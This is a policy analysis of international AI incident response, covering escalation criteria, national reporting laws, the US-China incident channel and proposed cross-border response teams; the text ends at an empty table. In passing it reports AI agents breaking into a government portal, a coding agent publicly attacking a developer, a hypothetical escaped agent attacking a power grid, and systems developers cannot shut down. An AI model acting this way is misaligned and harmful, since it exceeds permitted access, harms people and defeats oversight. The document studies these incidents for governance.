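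Just Security also proposed that governments agree in advance on a minimum response that each could carry out under its own laws, and this proposal fits the case better. Governments could have started with the images of children, which no country protects as free speech, and all given xAI the same demand and deadline. Technical experts could then have tried the same prompts from several countries to check whether the company had complied.

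## When an AI incident should trigger an international response

OpenAI recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. No agreed international rule set out which AI incidents other governments needed to hear about, or how soon. Escalation means moving an incident from national handling to international alert or response because it meets set criteria. Without such criteria, officials may ask for help only after the damage has spread, or report so many minor chatbot faults that recipients stop reading the reports. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that improvising everything during an AI crisis would probably take too long.

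### How health officials decide

The International Health Regulations contain a flowchart for this decision, called the decision instrument. Officials ask four questions about an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

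If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. An unexplained cluster of deaths in a border town could require notification before anyone knows the cause. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. For smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus and new subtypes of human influenza, they skip the questions and report even a single case. If an event doesn't meet the threshold, they reassess it when they learn more.

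The threshold for reporting health events is deliberately low. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a state must report any event that "may" be an international emergency, and that WHO's Director-General decides whether it is one.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the instrument on 175 past events. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The instrument flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts considered of international concern. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, so nearly two in three notifications would have been false alarms.

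Most of the difficulty came from the first two questions. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only 50% of the time, and on whether it was unusual 58% of the time. They agreed far more often on international spread (81%) and on travel or trade restrictions (96%). Because a single investigator applied the rules strictly, these results test the instrument rather than how consistently officials use it. In an earlier study, officials in different countries mostly reached the same answers, but the study covered too few events to show how often they were right. The officials notified less often when they used their own judgement than when they followed the criteria strictly.

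The best evidence on actual practice comes from *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021), a 2019 survey answered by 121 of the 196 national offices that report to WHO. About three quarters said they mostly or completely relied on the instrument when deciding whether to notify. But more than 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies, and a clear threshold helps only if the person applying it has the authority to notify WHO. After deciding that they had to notify, 28% usually took 48 to 72 hours to do so. When asked what affected timely reporting, 40% mentioned damage to their country's image and 33% tourism or trade. These are officials' own accounts, so they may understate how often politics delays a report.

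### Eight criteria for AI incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI. The researchers worked with Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI governance taskforce, and The Future Society, a non-profit. They started with 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and emergency rules in other fields, and kept those that were relevant, had a precedent and were practical to assess. For example, they dropped the attacker's intent because investigators rarely know it in the first hours and countries may need to cooperate whatever the intent.

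An assessor goes through the eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which offers information or support; or no international action.

| Criterion | Result | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard | Health officials can report before confirming a cause |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | If not, discard | EU cybersecurity law excludes national security |
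| 3. Does it meet an immediate trigger? | If so, escalate | Diseases that states must always report |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together | EU financial rules add up related IT failures over six months |
| 5. Has it caused severe harm? | If so, escalate | EU financial rules set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients |
| 6. Does its spread require international action? | Escalate or alert, depending on the spread | States must report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries |
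| 7. Does irreversible harm have effects abroad? | If so, escalate | Banks must set targets for restoring systems and data |
| 8. Was it a serious near miss that could recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard | Aviation and chemical safety rules cover near misses |

Criterion 3 has three triggers. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, when nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is that a developer cannot confirm it can correct or shut down its system. In these cases there may be little time to act, the harm could be severe and permanent, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the consequences.

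To find patterns under criterion 4, assessors look for a common cause. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Under criterion 5, they first check the type of harm and then rate it on a five-level scale, escalating the incident if the harm is at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic).

Under criterion 6, an incident escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries. It also escalates if harm is still spreading along a path that crosses borders and either containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it gets an alert.

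Criterion 7 covers harm that has stopped spreading but can't be undone. Assessors ask whether someone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state and repair the effects on society. For each, they estimate *D*, the share of the change that is permanent, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). For example, if someone poisons a model's training data, the developer may be able to block the source at once but might have to retrain the model to restore it. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for everything that depends on control. Early on, assessors use the highest *D* that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more. This makes them less likely to dismiss a disaster too soon, but it also leads to more false alarms, because early evidence seldom rules out the worst case.

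### The ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents and on variants with some of the facts changed. Five incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were dismissed.

| Incident | Result | Deciding factor | Effect of a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm | Similar attacks with other developers' models would add a pattern |
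| Grok produced sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Cross-border spread | None needed |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss | Escalate if criminals used the exposed credentials for payments |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread | A sudden rise among children would strengthen the case |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a developer who had rejected its work | Alert | Near miss | Probably escalate if there were many such attacks |
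| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI role | Escalate at once if AI helped to make the poison |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use | None |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause | Full assessment if the chatbot encouraged the attacker |
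| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Severe combined harm | Still escalate if it involved more developers |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm | Still escalate if it targeted one sector |

The framework worked best for distinct events with a clear AI role and severe harm. The paper doesn't always apply its own rules consistently. Criterion 2 excludes no field of use, but the researchers dismissed the Israeli case because it was military. They considered it potentially the most severe of the ten cases, and they suggest that such cases should at least be recorded and referred to another body.

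The severity ratings are also inconsistent. In one passage, the Grok images meet the severity threshold, but in the detailed results they are rated level 3, below the threshold, and qualify because they spread across at least 12 jurisdictions. The psychological harm case is rated level 3 in one place and level 4 in another. If the scale's users couldn't settle on a rating without time pressure, a duty officer working under pressure would find it even harder. The scale also has no adjustment for child victims.

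Ten incidents are a small sample, and the last two in the table overlap. More importantly, the researchers who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results. No independent panel decided which incidents deserved an international response, so, unlike the health study, this test can't give a rate of missed incidents or false alarms. The researchers recommend trying the framework with policymakers and developers. That trial should include many minor incidents, because a framework that escalated everything would also have caught all five serious cases.

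### What the criteria depend on

A trigger needs a clear definition of the event and someone with the data to check whether it has happened. Gomez and colleagues describe these as layers that depend on each other. "Severe psychological harm" cannot work as a threshold until people agree on how to measure it, and an agreed measure is useless if the assessor cannot see the relevant records.

The person who has to judge whether a criterion is met may not have the evidence. Under criterion 3, Hugging Face would have needed to know whether the developer could shut down the agents attacking it, but at first it did not know who the developer was. Developers usually see the early signs of an incident but have the least incentive to report them, and they often can't see the harm that follows.

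Finding a pattern requires reports from several companies, and sometimes evidence that no AI company has. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the links in the Russian campaign, partly after the framework's time limits had passed. The proposal has no way to reopen an expired period when new evidence connects older incidents.

Another gap is that AI incidents have no record of national capacity comparable to the one for health, where 196 states report each year on 15 capacities under the health regulations. Criterion 6 is whether the affected country can cope, which is hard to assess during a crisis.

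The researchers' comparison with existing laws identifies four design patterns that could cause officials to miss serious incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, makes stolen weights reportable only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A developer may detect the theft and never learn about the injury.
- **Assessing incidents one at a time.** A single fake image may fall below a threshold that thousands together would pass. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a rule for adding such incidents up.
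- **Using legal terms that are hard to test.** The AI Act includes any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer can't check that quickly without simpler signs agreed in advance.
- **Treating ongoing harm as a single event.** Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear start or end, so it either never triggers a report or triggers one permanently.

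Waiting for perfect definitions would cause delay. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with imperfect working definitions and improving them through use. This approach is reasonable for alerts between technical staff but riskier for deciding to accuse a company or another state.

### Monitoring ongoing harm

Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance level for continuous harm and escalating when the harm exceeds it. Banks treat fraud this way, expecting some losses every day and investigating when losses move outside the normal range.

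OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These figures measure different things, so they are not comparable. Before a rise in such rates could trigger an international response, developers would first need common categories, then continuous measurements instead of occasional studies, and finally agreed limits on how much a rate may rise and for how long.

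Suppose the limit is a 20% increase lasting two weeks. If a new version of ChatGPT raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.10%, the increase would be 43% and about 214,000 more people would be affected each week. If that increase lasted two weeks, it would trigger a review, even though no single conversation looked like an international incident.

A tolerance level can make the existing amount of harm seem acceptable, which is a serious drawback. A slowly rising rate might also never exceed a limit on sudden increases, so the rules would need a fixed ceiling too. If a company improved its detection, its measured rate could rise while its users were no worse off. Someone outside the company would have to check whether a rise came from more harm or better detection.

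### The alleged ricin plot, step by step

In November 2025 Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They made arrests in the state of Gujarat, seized chemicals, and found evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. The table compares this case with a hypothetical one in which a chatbot helped choose the targets but gave no expert advice on the poison.

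| Question | Real case | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Unknown | Yes |
| 2. Is it in scope? | Not reached | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger? | Not reached | No, because the chatbot gave no expert help with the weapon |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Not reached | Unknown without other developers' records, so assess it alone |
| 5. Severe harm? | Not reached | No, because the authorities stopped the plot |
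| 6. Harmful spread? | Not reached | No |
| 7. Irreversible harm with effects abroad? | Not reached | No |
| 8. Serious near miss that could recur? | Not reached | Yes, because other chatbots might give the same help |
| Result | Discard | Alert |

If the records instead showed expert help with making ricin, the process would end at criterion 3 with immediate escalation. The outcome therefore depends on the suspect's chat history, if there is one. The police and the AI company would hold it, and neither is likely to share it freely.

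Gomez and colleagues discarded the real case and asked whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. Their written rule for criterion 1 is already close to a hold. When confidence is low and the evidence is incomplete, an assessor should keep the incident open while looking for more. The flowchart, however, offers only yes or no. A hold would work better with a named person responsible for it and a deadline, such as 24 hours for the company to say whether the suspect had an account.

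### False alarms and missed alarms

The main dispute is how much evidence to require before alerting other countries. The case for acting on suspicion is that proof often arrives too late to help. In the Hugging Face case, requiring officials to identify the developer first would have delayed a warning by at least four days.

The case for waiting is that false alarms also do damage. They make people slower to respond next time, and they can disrupt services and harm a company or country that did nothing wrong. WHO can tolerate many false alarms partly because it receives few notifications. By December 2011, more than four years after the regulations took effect, its secure website listed only 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

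AI incidents could be much more numerous. If there were 10,000 minor incidents and ten serious ones, a test with the same error rates as the health instrument would catch nine or ten of the serious incidents but also raise about 6,200 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 650 would be real. The true share would probably be higher, since many trivial AI incidents are easier to rule out than a new disease. Even so, a test that works for a few dangerous outbreaks could produce too many false alarms for an office that receives every developer's reports to handle.

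### Graded alerts

The dispute is easier to settle if officials don't have to choose between silence and a full international response. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicion is correct, *B* the benefit of acting now if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Cheap, private steps therefore need much less evidence than costly, public ones. The values below are invented.

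| Action | *B* | *C* | Minimum *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to save its records | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Warn other governments confidentially | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Send a response team | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Publicly blame a company or state | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Officials can't calculate these probabilities precisely during an incident, but they can agree beforehand on what evidence each step requires. A forum post, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, similarly argues for using an agreed technical channel when a foreign connection seems plausible, before anyone assigns blame in public.

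Other fields already separate some of these decisions. A state can notify WHO without anyone declaring an emergency. Under EU cybersecurity law, organisations send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, so they don't have to explain everything in the first message. The nuclear system has a seven-level severity scale for informing the public, but a state's duty to notify depends on whether radiation could cross a border.

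More levels are not always better. In 2018 the committee that coordinates international humanitarian agencies replaced its three emergency levels with a single decision on whether to scale up. Officials worried about their country's image may also choose the lowest level and leave the incident there. A time limit would make this harder. For example, the hold could automatically become a confidential alert if a developer hasn't answered a basic question within 24 hours. Alerts should also expire unless someone renews them with new evidence, or the list of open alerts will soon be too long to be useful.

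## Reporting AI incidents to other governments

Criteria for escalation only help if a report reaches an official who can apply them. A report from an AI developer would normally go first to the developer's own government and then to the government of the affected country. Laws in the EU, China and some American states cover parts of the first step, but no international rule requires the second for AI incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI eventually emailed the Australian agency directly.

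### Reporting duties in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

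- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the act only requires companies to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused in 2025, so it must report incidents but isn't bound by the fixed deadlines. In November 2025, the Commission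 proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to report AI incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in 2027.

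China has the shortest deadlines, though they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report relatively serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. A break-in by an AI agent could fall under these rules, but a chatbot that encouraged self-harm probably would not. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, but the plan does not specify which faults developers should report or how soon.

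| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Can the recipient pass it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority, which informs the Commission | 2–15 days | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| AI Act, most capable models | AI Office | No fixed limit; 2–15 days under the code | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Federal government only; no provision for other states |
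| China's cyber incident rules | Sector regulator and police, or the internet authority | 1–4 hours for most operators | No provision |

The AI Act is the most useful of these laws for a foreign government. It lets the Commission and EU members exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides already have an arrangement to protect it. But it doesn't require them to share anything, and negotiating an arrangement during an incident could take longer than the incident lasts.

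A Californian report can reach the federal government, where an official would have to decide whether to warn another country. In China, a separate rule on software vulnerabilities bars companies and researchers from giving details of undisclosed ones to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese developer might therefore break Chinese law if it emailed a foreign agency about an unrepaired portal, as OpenAI did.

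The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered a report under either SB 53 or the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt, the portal kept running and the files held only aggregated statistics. Without a report, no government would have had anything to pass on to others.

### What developers tell each other

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop the US standards agency held in May, members share information about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around the safeguards, and about threats, such as the methods attackers use to steal or manipulate a model. They also warn each other about dangerous capabilities,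 including help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

The slides separate this exchange from incident reporting and incident response. For example, one developer might tell the others about a new way to get around a model's safeguards. If criminals then used the method to cause serious harm, the developer might have to report the incident to an authority. The response would be to block the criminals' accounts and repair the safeguards. The exchange is continuous and goes in several directions, while a report normally goes one way, from a company to a regulator.

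Governments can take part in information sharing generally, but the Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting. The slides describe no right for governments to see what its members exchange, so officials depend on a member choosing to tell them. The victim of an incident may also be outside the Forum.

Some privacy is justified, because if every warning to a competitor created a legal duty to report, company lawyers might tell engineers to share less. The NIST slides list this among the mistakes to avoid, along with deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The companies would also benefit from fewer duties and longer deadlines, so governments shouldn't treat this advice as neutral. Governments would want to know about a weakness that affects several companies' models, and members could give officials a summary without revealing who reported it or how to exploit it.

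The slides also caution that a reporting law is no substitute for the ability to respond. A regulator that receives a perfect report on Friday evening still needs someone who can act on it that night.

### Two designs for a reporting system

Alejandro Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) proposes requiring developers to explain, before releasing a frontier system, why it does not threaten national security. If an incident occurred, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then help to change the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega justifies these steps by comparing them with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

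Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews earlier research and nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, and identifies seven dimensions on which a designer has to make a choice. The table applies these dimensions to SB 53.

| Dimension | The choice in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Protect the public from catastrophic risks |
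| Who sends and receives reports | Developers and members of the public report to the state emergency office |
| Type of incident | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models |
| How far the risk has become real | Mostly after death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Published summaries leave out names |
| What happens afterwards | The office reviews reports and publishes a yearly summary from 2027 |

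Ortega recommends one set of choices, while Wei and Heim explain when different choices make sense. A 24-hour deadline suits an emergency in which officials may need to warn hospitals or banks. A system for learning from near misses depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which they do more readily if they don't expect punishment. In American aviation, for example, NASA rather than the regulator collects voluntary safety reports and removes the names. A government could run both, requiring developers to report a short list of incidents quickly and offering a confidential channel for the rest.

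Ortega's deadline is compatible with the Forum-style advice to allow time for analysis if the first notice can be incomplete, as EU cybersecurity law permits.

In the Medicare case, Ortega's deadline would have brought earlier notice, but only to the US government, and a break-in at a foreign statistics portal might not count as a threat to American national security. Both designs focus on reporting within the United States. A version for cross-border incidents would also need to require the agency to tell the affected country within, say, another 24 hours, unless a named official records a reason for waiting.

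### The network of AI safety and security institutes

The international network of national AI institutes, which might seem the obvious bodies to pass on these warnings, has a founding mission that covers research, common methods for testing models, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and help for countries with less technical capacity. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China, launched the network in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, for example of how well models and AI agents behave in different languages.

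The network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the new name describes its work accurately. Incident response is not part of its mission. It has no published duty to answer alerts at night, no roster of responders and no power to make a developer hand over records.

The institutes would still be useful contacts because their staff understand how models fail. Britain's AISI has investigated an incident of its own in detail. But Australia's institute heard late about the Medicare breach, and technical knowledge is of little use if an institute is not on the contact list. The rapid-response network that Just Security proposed would give the institutes a new job, which their governments would have to authorise and staff.

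### The US–China incident channel

The most significant agreement on AI alerts so far is between the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had proposed a hotline on the Cold War model shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. More than two years then passed without another official dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

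Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The US left export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

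The two governments announced the agreement after the leaders' summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. In the White House's version, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version is almost identical but has "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits. Another exchange is planned "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

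The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The change of name would matter only if someone later argued that "super intelligence" excluded an ordinary chatbot or a small open model. Defining the systems covered would prevent that argument.

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent warned that their interests would not always coincide.

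A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

Staffing may be the hardest of these to settle. During the earlier dialogue, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw it more as part of stabilising relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury Secretary has been the main American spokesperson. China's commerce ministry said the first new AI dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Trade officials can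 get a leader's attention, but they would need engineers on call to understand an alert. An incident channel attached to trade talks could also suffer if those talks collapse, even if the negotiators keep chip controls off its agenda.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. There is no public record of a separate session between officials that month, or of any decision on the channel's staff, thresholds or procedures.

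The public results from Shenzhen were more general. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement could reduce the danger of machines starting a war, but it doesn't help a duty officer decide whether to report an escaped AI agent. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

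### Regular contact and candour

Two governments can easily announce a hotline but may never use it. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, whose engineers see an attack coming from American servers. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake such an event for a deliberate attack. A call would help only if the American official knew the facts and the Chinese official had some reason to believe them.

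Several researchers therefore put more weight on regular contact than on the line itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the point in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. Officials who meet every few months can agree on terms and rehearse an alert before they need to send a real one.

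The maritime talks also show that even regular contact can stop. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A government may cut off contact during a political crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Governments could agree to keep the alert channel open even when either side suspends the wider dialogue.

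Regular meetings can also waste time. A former US diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or failed because of unrelated disputes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that each government needs agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further action. Otherwise, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

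Even a well-staffed channel depends on candour, which rivals have good reasons to avoid. Reporting an incident can reveal what a model can do, how badly its developer protected it, or which foreign networks it entered. The recipient may also suspect that an "accident" is a cover story for espionage. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman described the context of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security as one of "mutual interest" without mutual trust. Mutual interest may be enough for some alerts, since neither country would benefit from retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered.

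A calculation shows why a record of honest reporting would be valuable. Suppose a cyberattack hits American hospitals, and officials think there is a 40% chance that it came from an accident at a Chinese developer. Beijing sends no alert. The probabilities below are invented, and they assume that any true alert would have arrived by now and that China never reports an accident that didn't happen.

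| Share of such accidents China reports | Chance of a Chinese accident after no alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 6% |
| 30% | about 32% |

When the more candid partner reports nothing, investigators can nearly rule out an accident and look for other explanations, but the less candid partner's silence is little evidence either way. The two governments could start building a record of candor by reporting minor incidents that reveal nothing sensitive. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, as cited by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information.

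The same calculation applies to American alerts. Even with better relations with Beijing, the US government could not report an accident it had not heard about, and no general federal law requires American developers to tell it about one.

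## How a cross-border team for AI crises could work

Most proposals for handling an AI crisis across borders would help governments warn each other, but few would supply anyone to work on the problem. The clearest exception is Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries. The teams would diagnose the threat, keep it from escalating and help countries coordinate, in both an advisory and an operational role. The recommendation is only two paragraphs long and does not specify the teams' size, powers or budget.

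### What the proposals ask for

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have several other tools ready before a crisis. One is an "off-the-shelf" agreement, which diplomats draft in calm times and keep until there is the political will to use it. The United States had drafted a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before governments agreed to do so in 2016. An AI agreement would set out the main duties in advance and include optional parts for different crises. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could also write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

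The Future Society, the non-profit that helped develop the escalation criteria, has published a six-pillar plan. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, the organisation argues that existing ways to share information about cross-border AI risks and respond to them are inadequate. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response. A coordinated response could involve a team, but these measures would mainly connect national authorities.

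Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, also recommends that countries coordinate by naming national points of contact, agreeing on what incident reports should contain, setting up secure channels and holding cross-border exercises. At home, governments would keep mandatory reporting separate from the work of containing an incident. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, reports that incident response and international collaboration are the last two of Microsoft's five requests to American lawmakers.

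Microsoft sells AI, cloud computing and incident response, so it has a commercial interest in the AI safety rules it proposed to Congress. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects it of using them to hold back smaller rivals. That criticism applies best to government testing and customer checks, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Governments would do most of the work on contact points and exercises, which are worth having even if Microsoft gains some customers from them.

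Coordination alone is not enough if countries have no plan for an AI crisis. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that the United States has state reporting laws but no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Existing plans may also fail. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents at a closed meeting in London. Their concerns, summarised in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, included untested response plans and staff who may have forgotten their training.

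### The capability-planning pilot

Governments can't prepare for everything, so they have to decide which capabilities to build first. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried out a way to do this without guessing which crisis is most likely in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They collected 28 varied scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats or cyberattacks, and asked which government capabilities would help in each one.

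A capability is an action paired with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. The researchers judged whether a scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same scores. Under a "no-regret" rule, it favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. Under a "decisive-only" rule, it counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis.

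International joint action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most rules. The order changed under the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios. Cutting off the deployed system met it in 32%, the highest share. This makes sense because getting the right officials together helps in almost any crisis but rarely ends one.

These results are too limited to base a budget on. The researchers did the rating themselves, covering 13 of 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. No government has used some of these capabilities, so the scores are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say that their ranking is tentative and that another team would have chosen different scenarios.

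The pilot is still useful for deciding what a team should work on. In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the ratings identified a capability that a government would need but could not improvise. The figure for cyberattacks was 36%, because existing institutions can do some of the work. If a larger study finds a similar difference, a new team should concentrate on AI systems that nobody can control and leave ordinary hacking to existing cyber teams.

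A team also depends on others' capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential. Excellent investigators would achieve little if nobody had the authority to make a cloud company disconnect a server. The team needs direct contact with the people who have that authority, but doesn't need to have it itself.

### Four possible hosts

Someone has to keep the roster, answer requests and send the team. The table compares four candidates.

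| Host | Skill | Access | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
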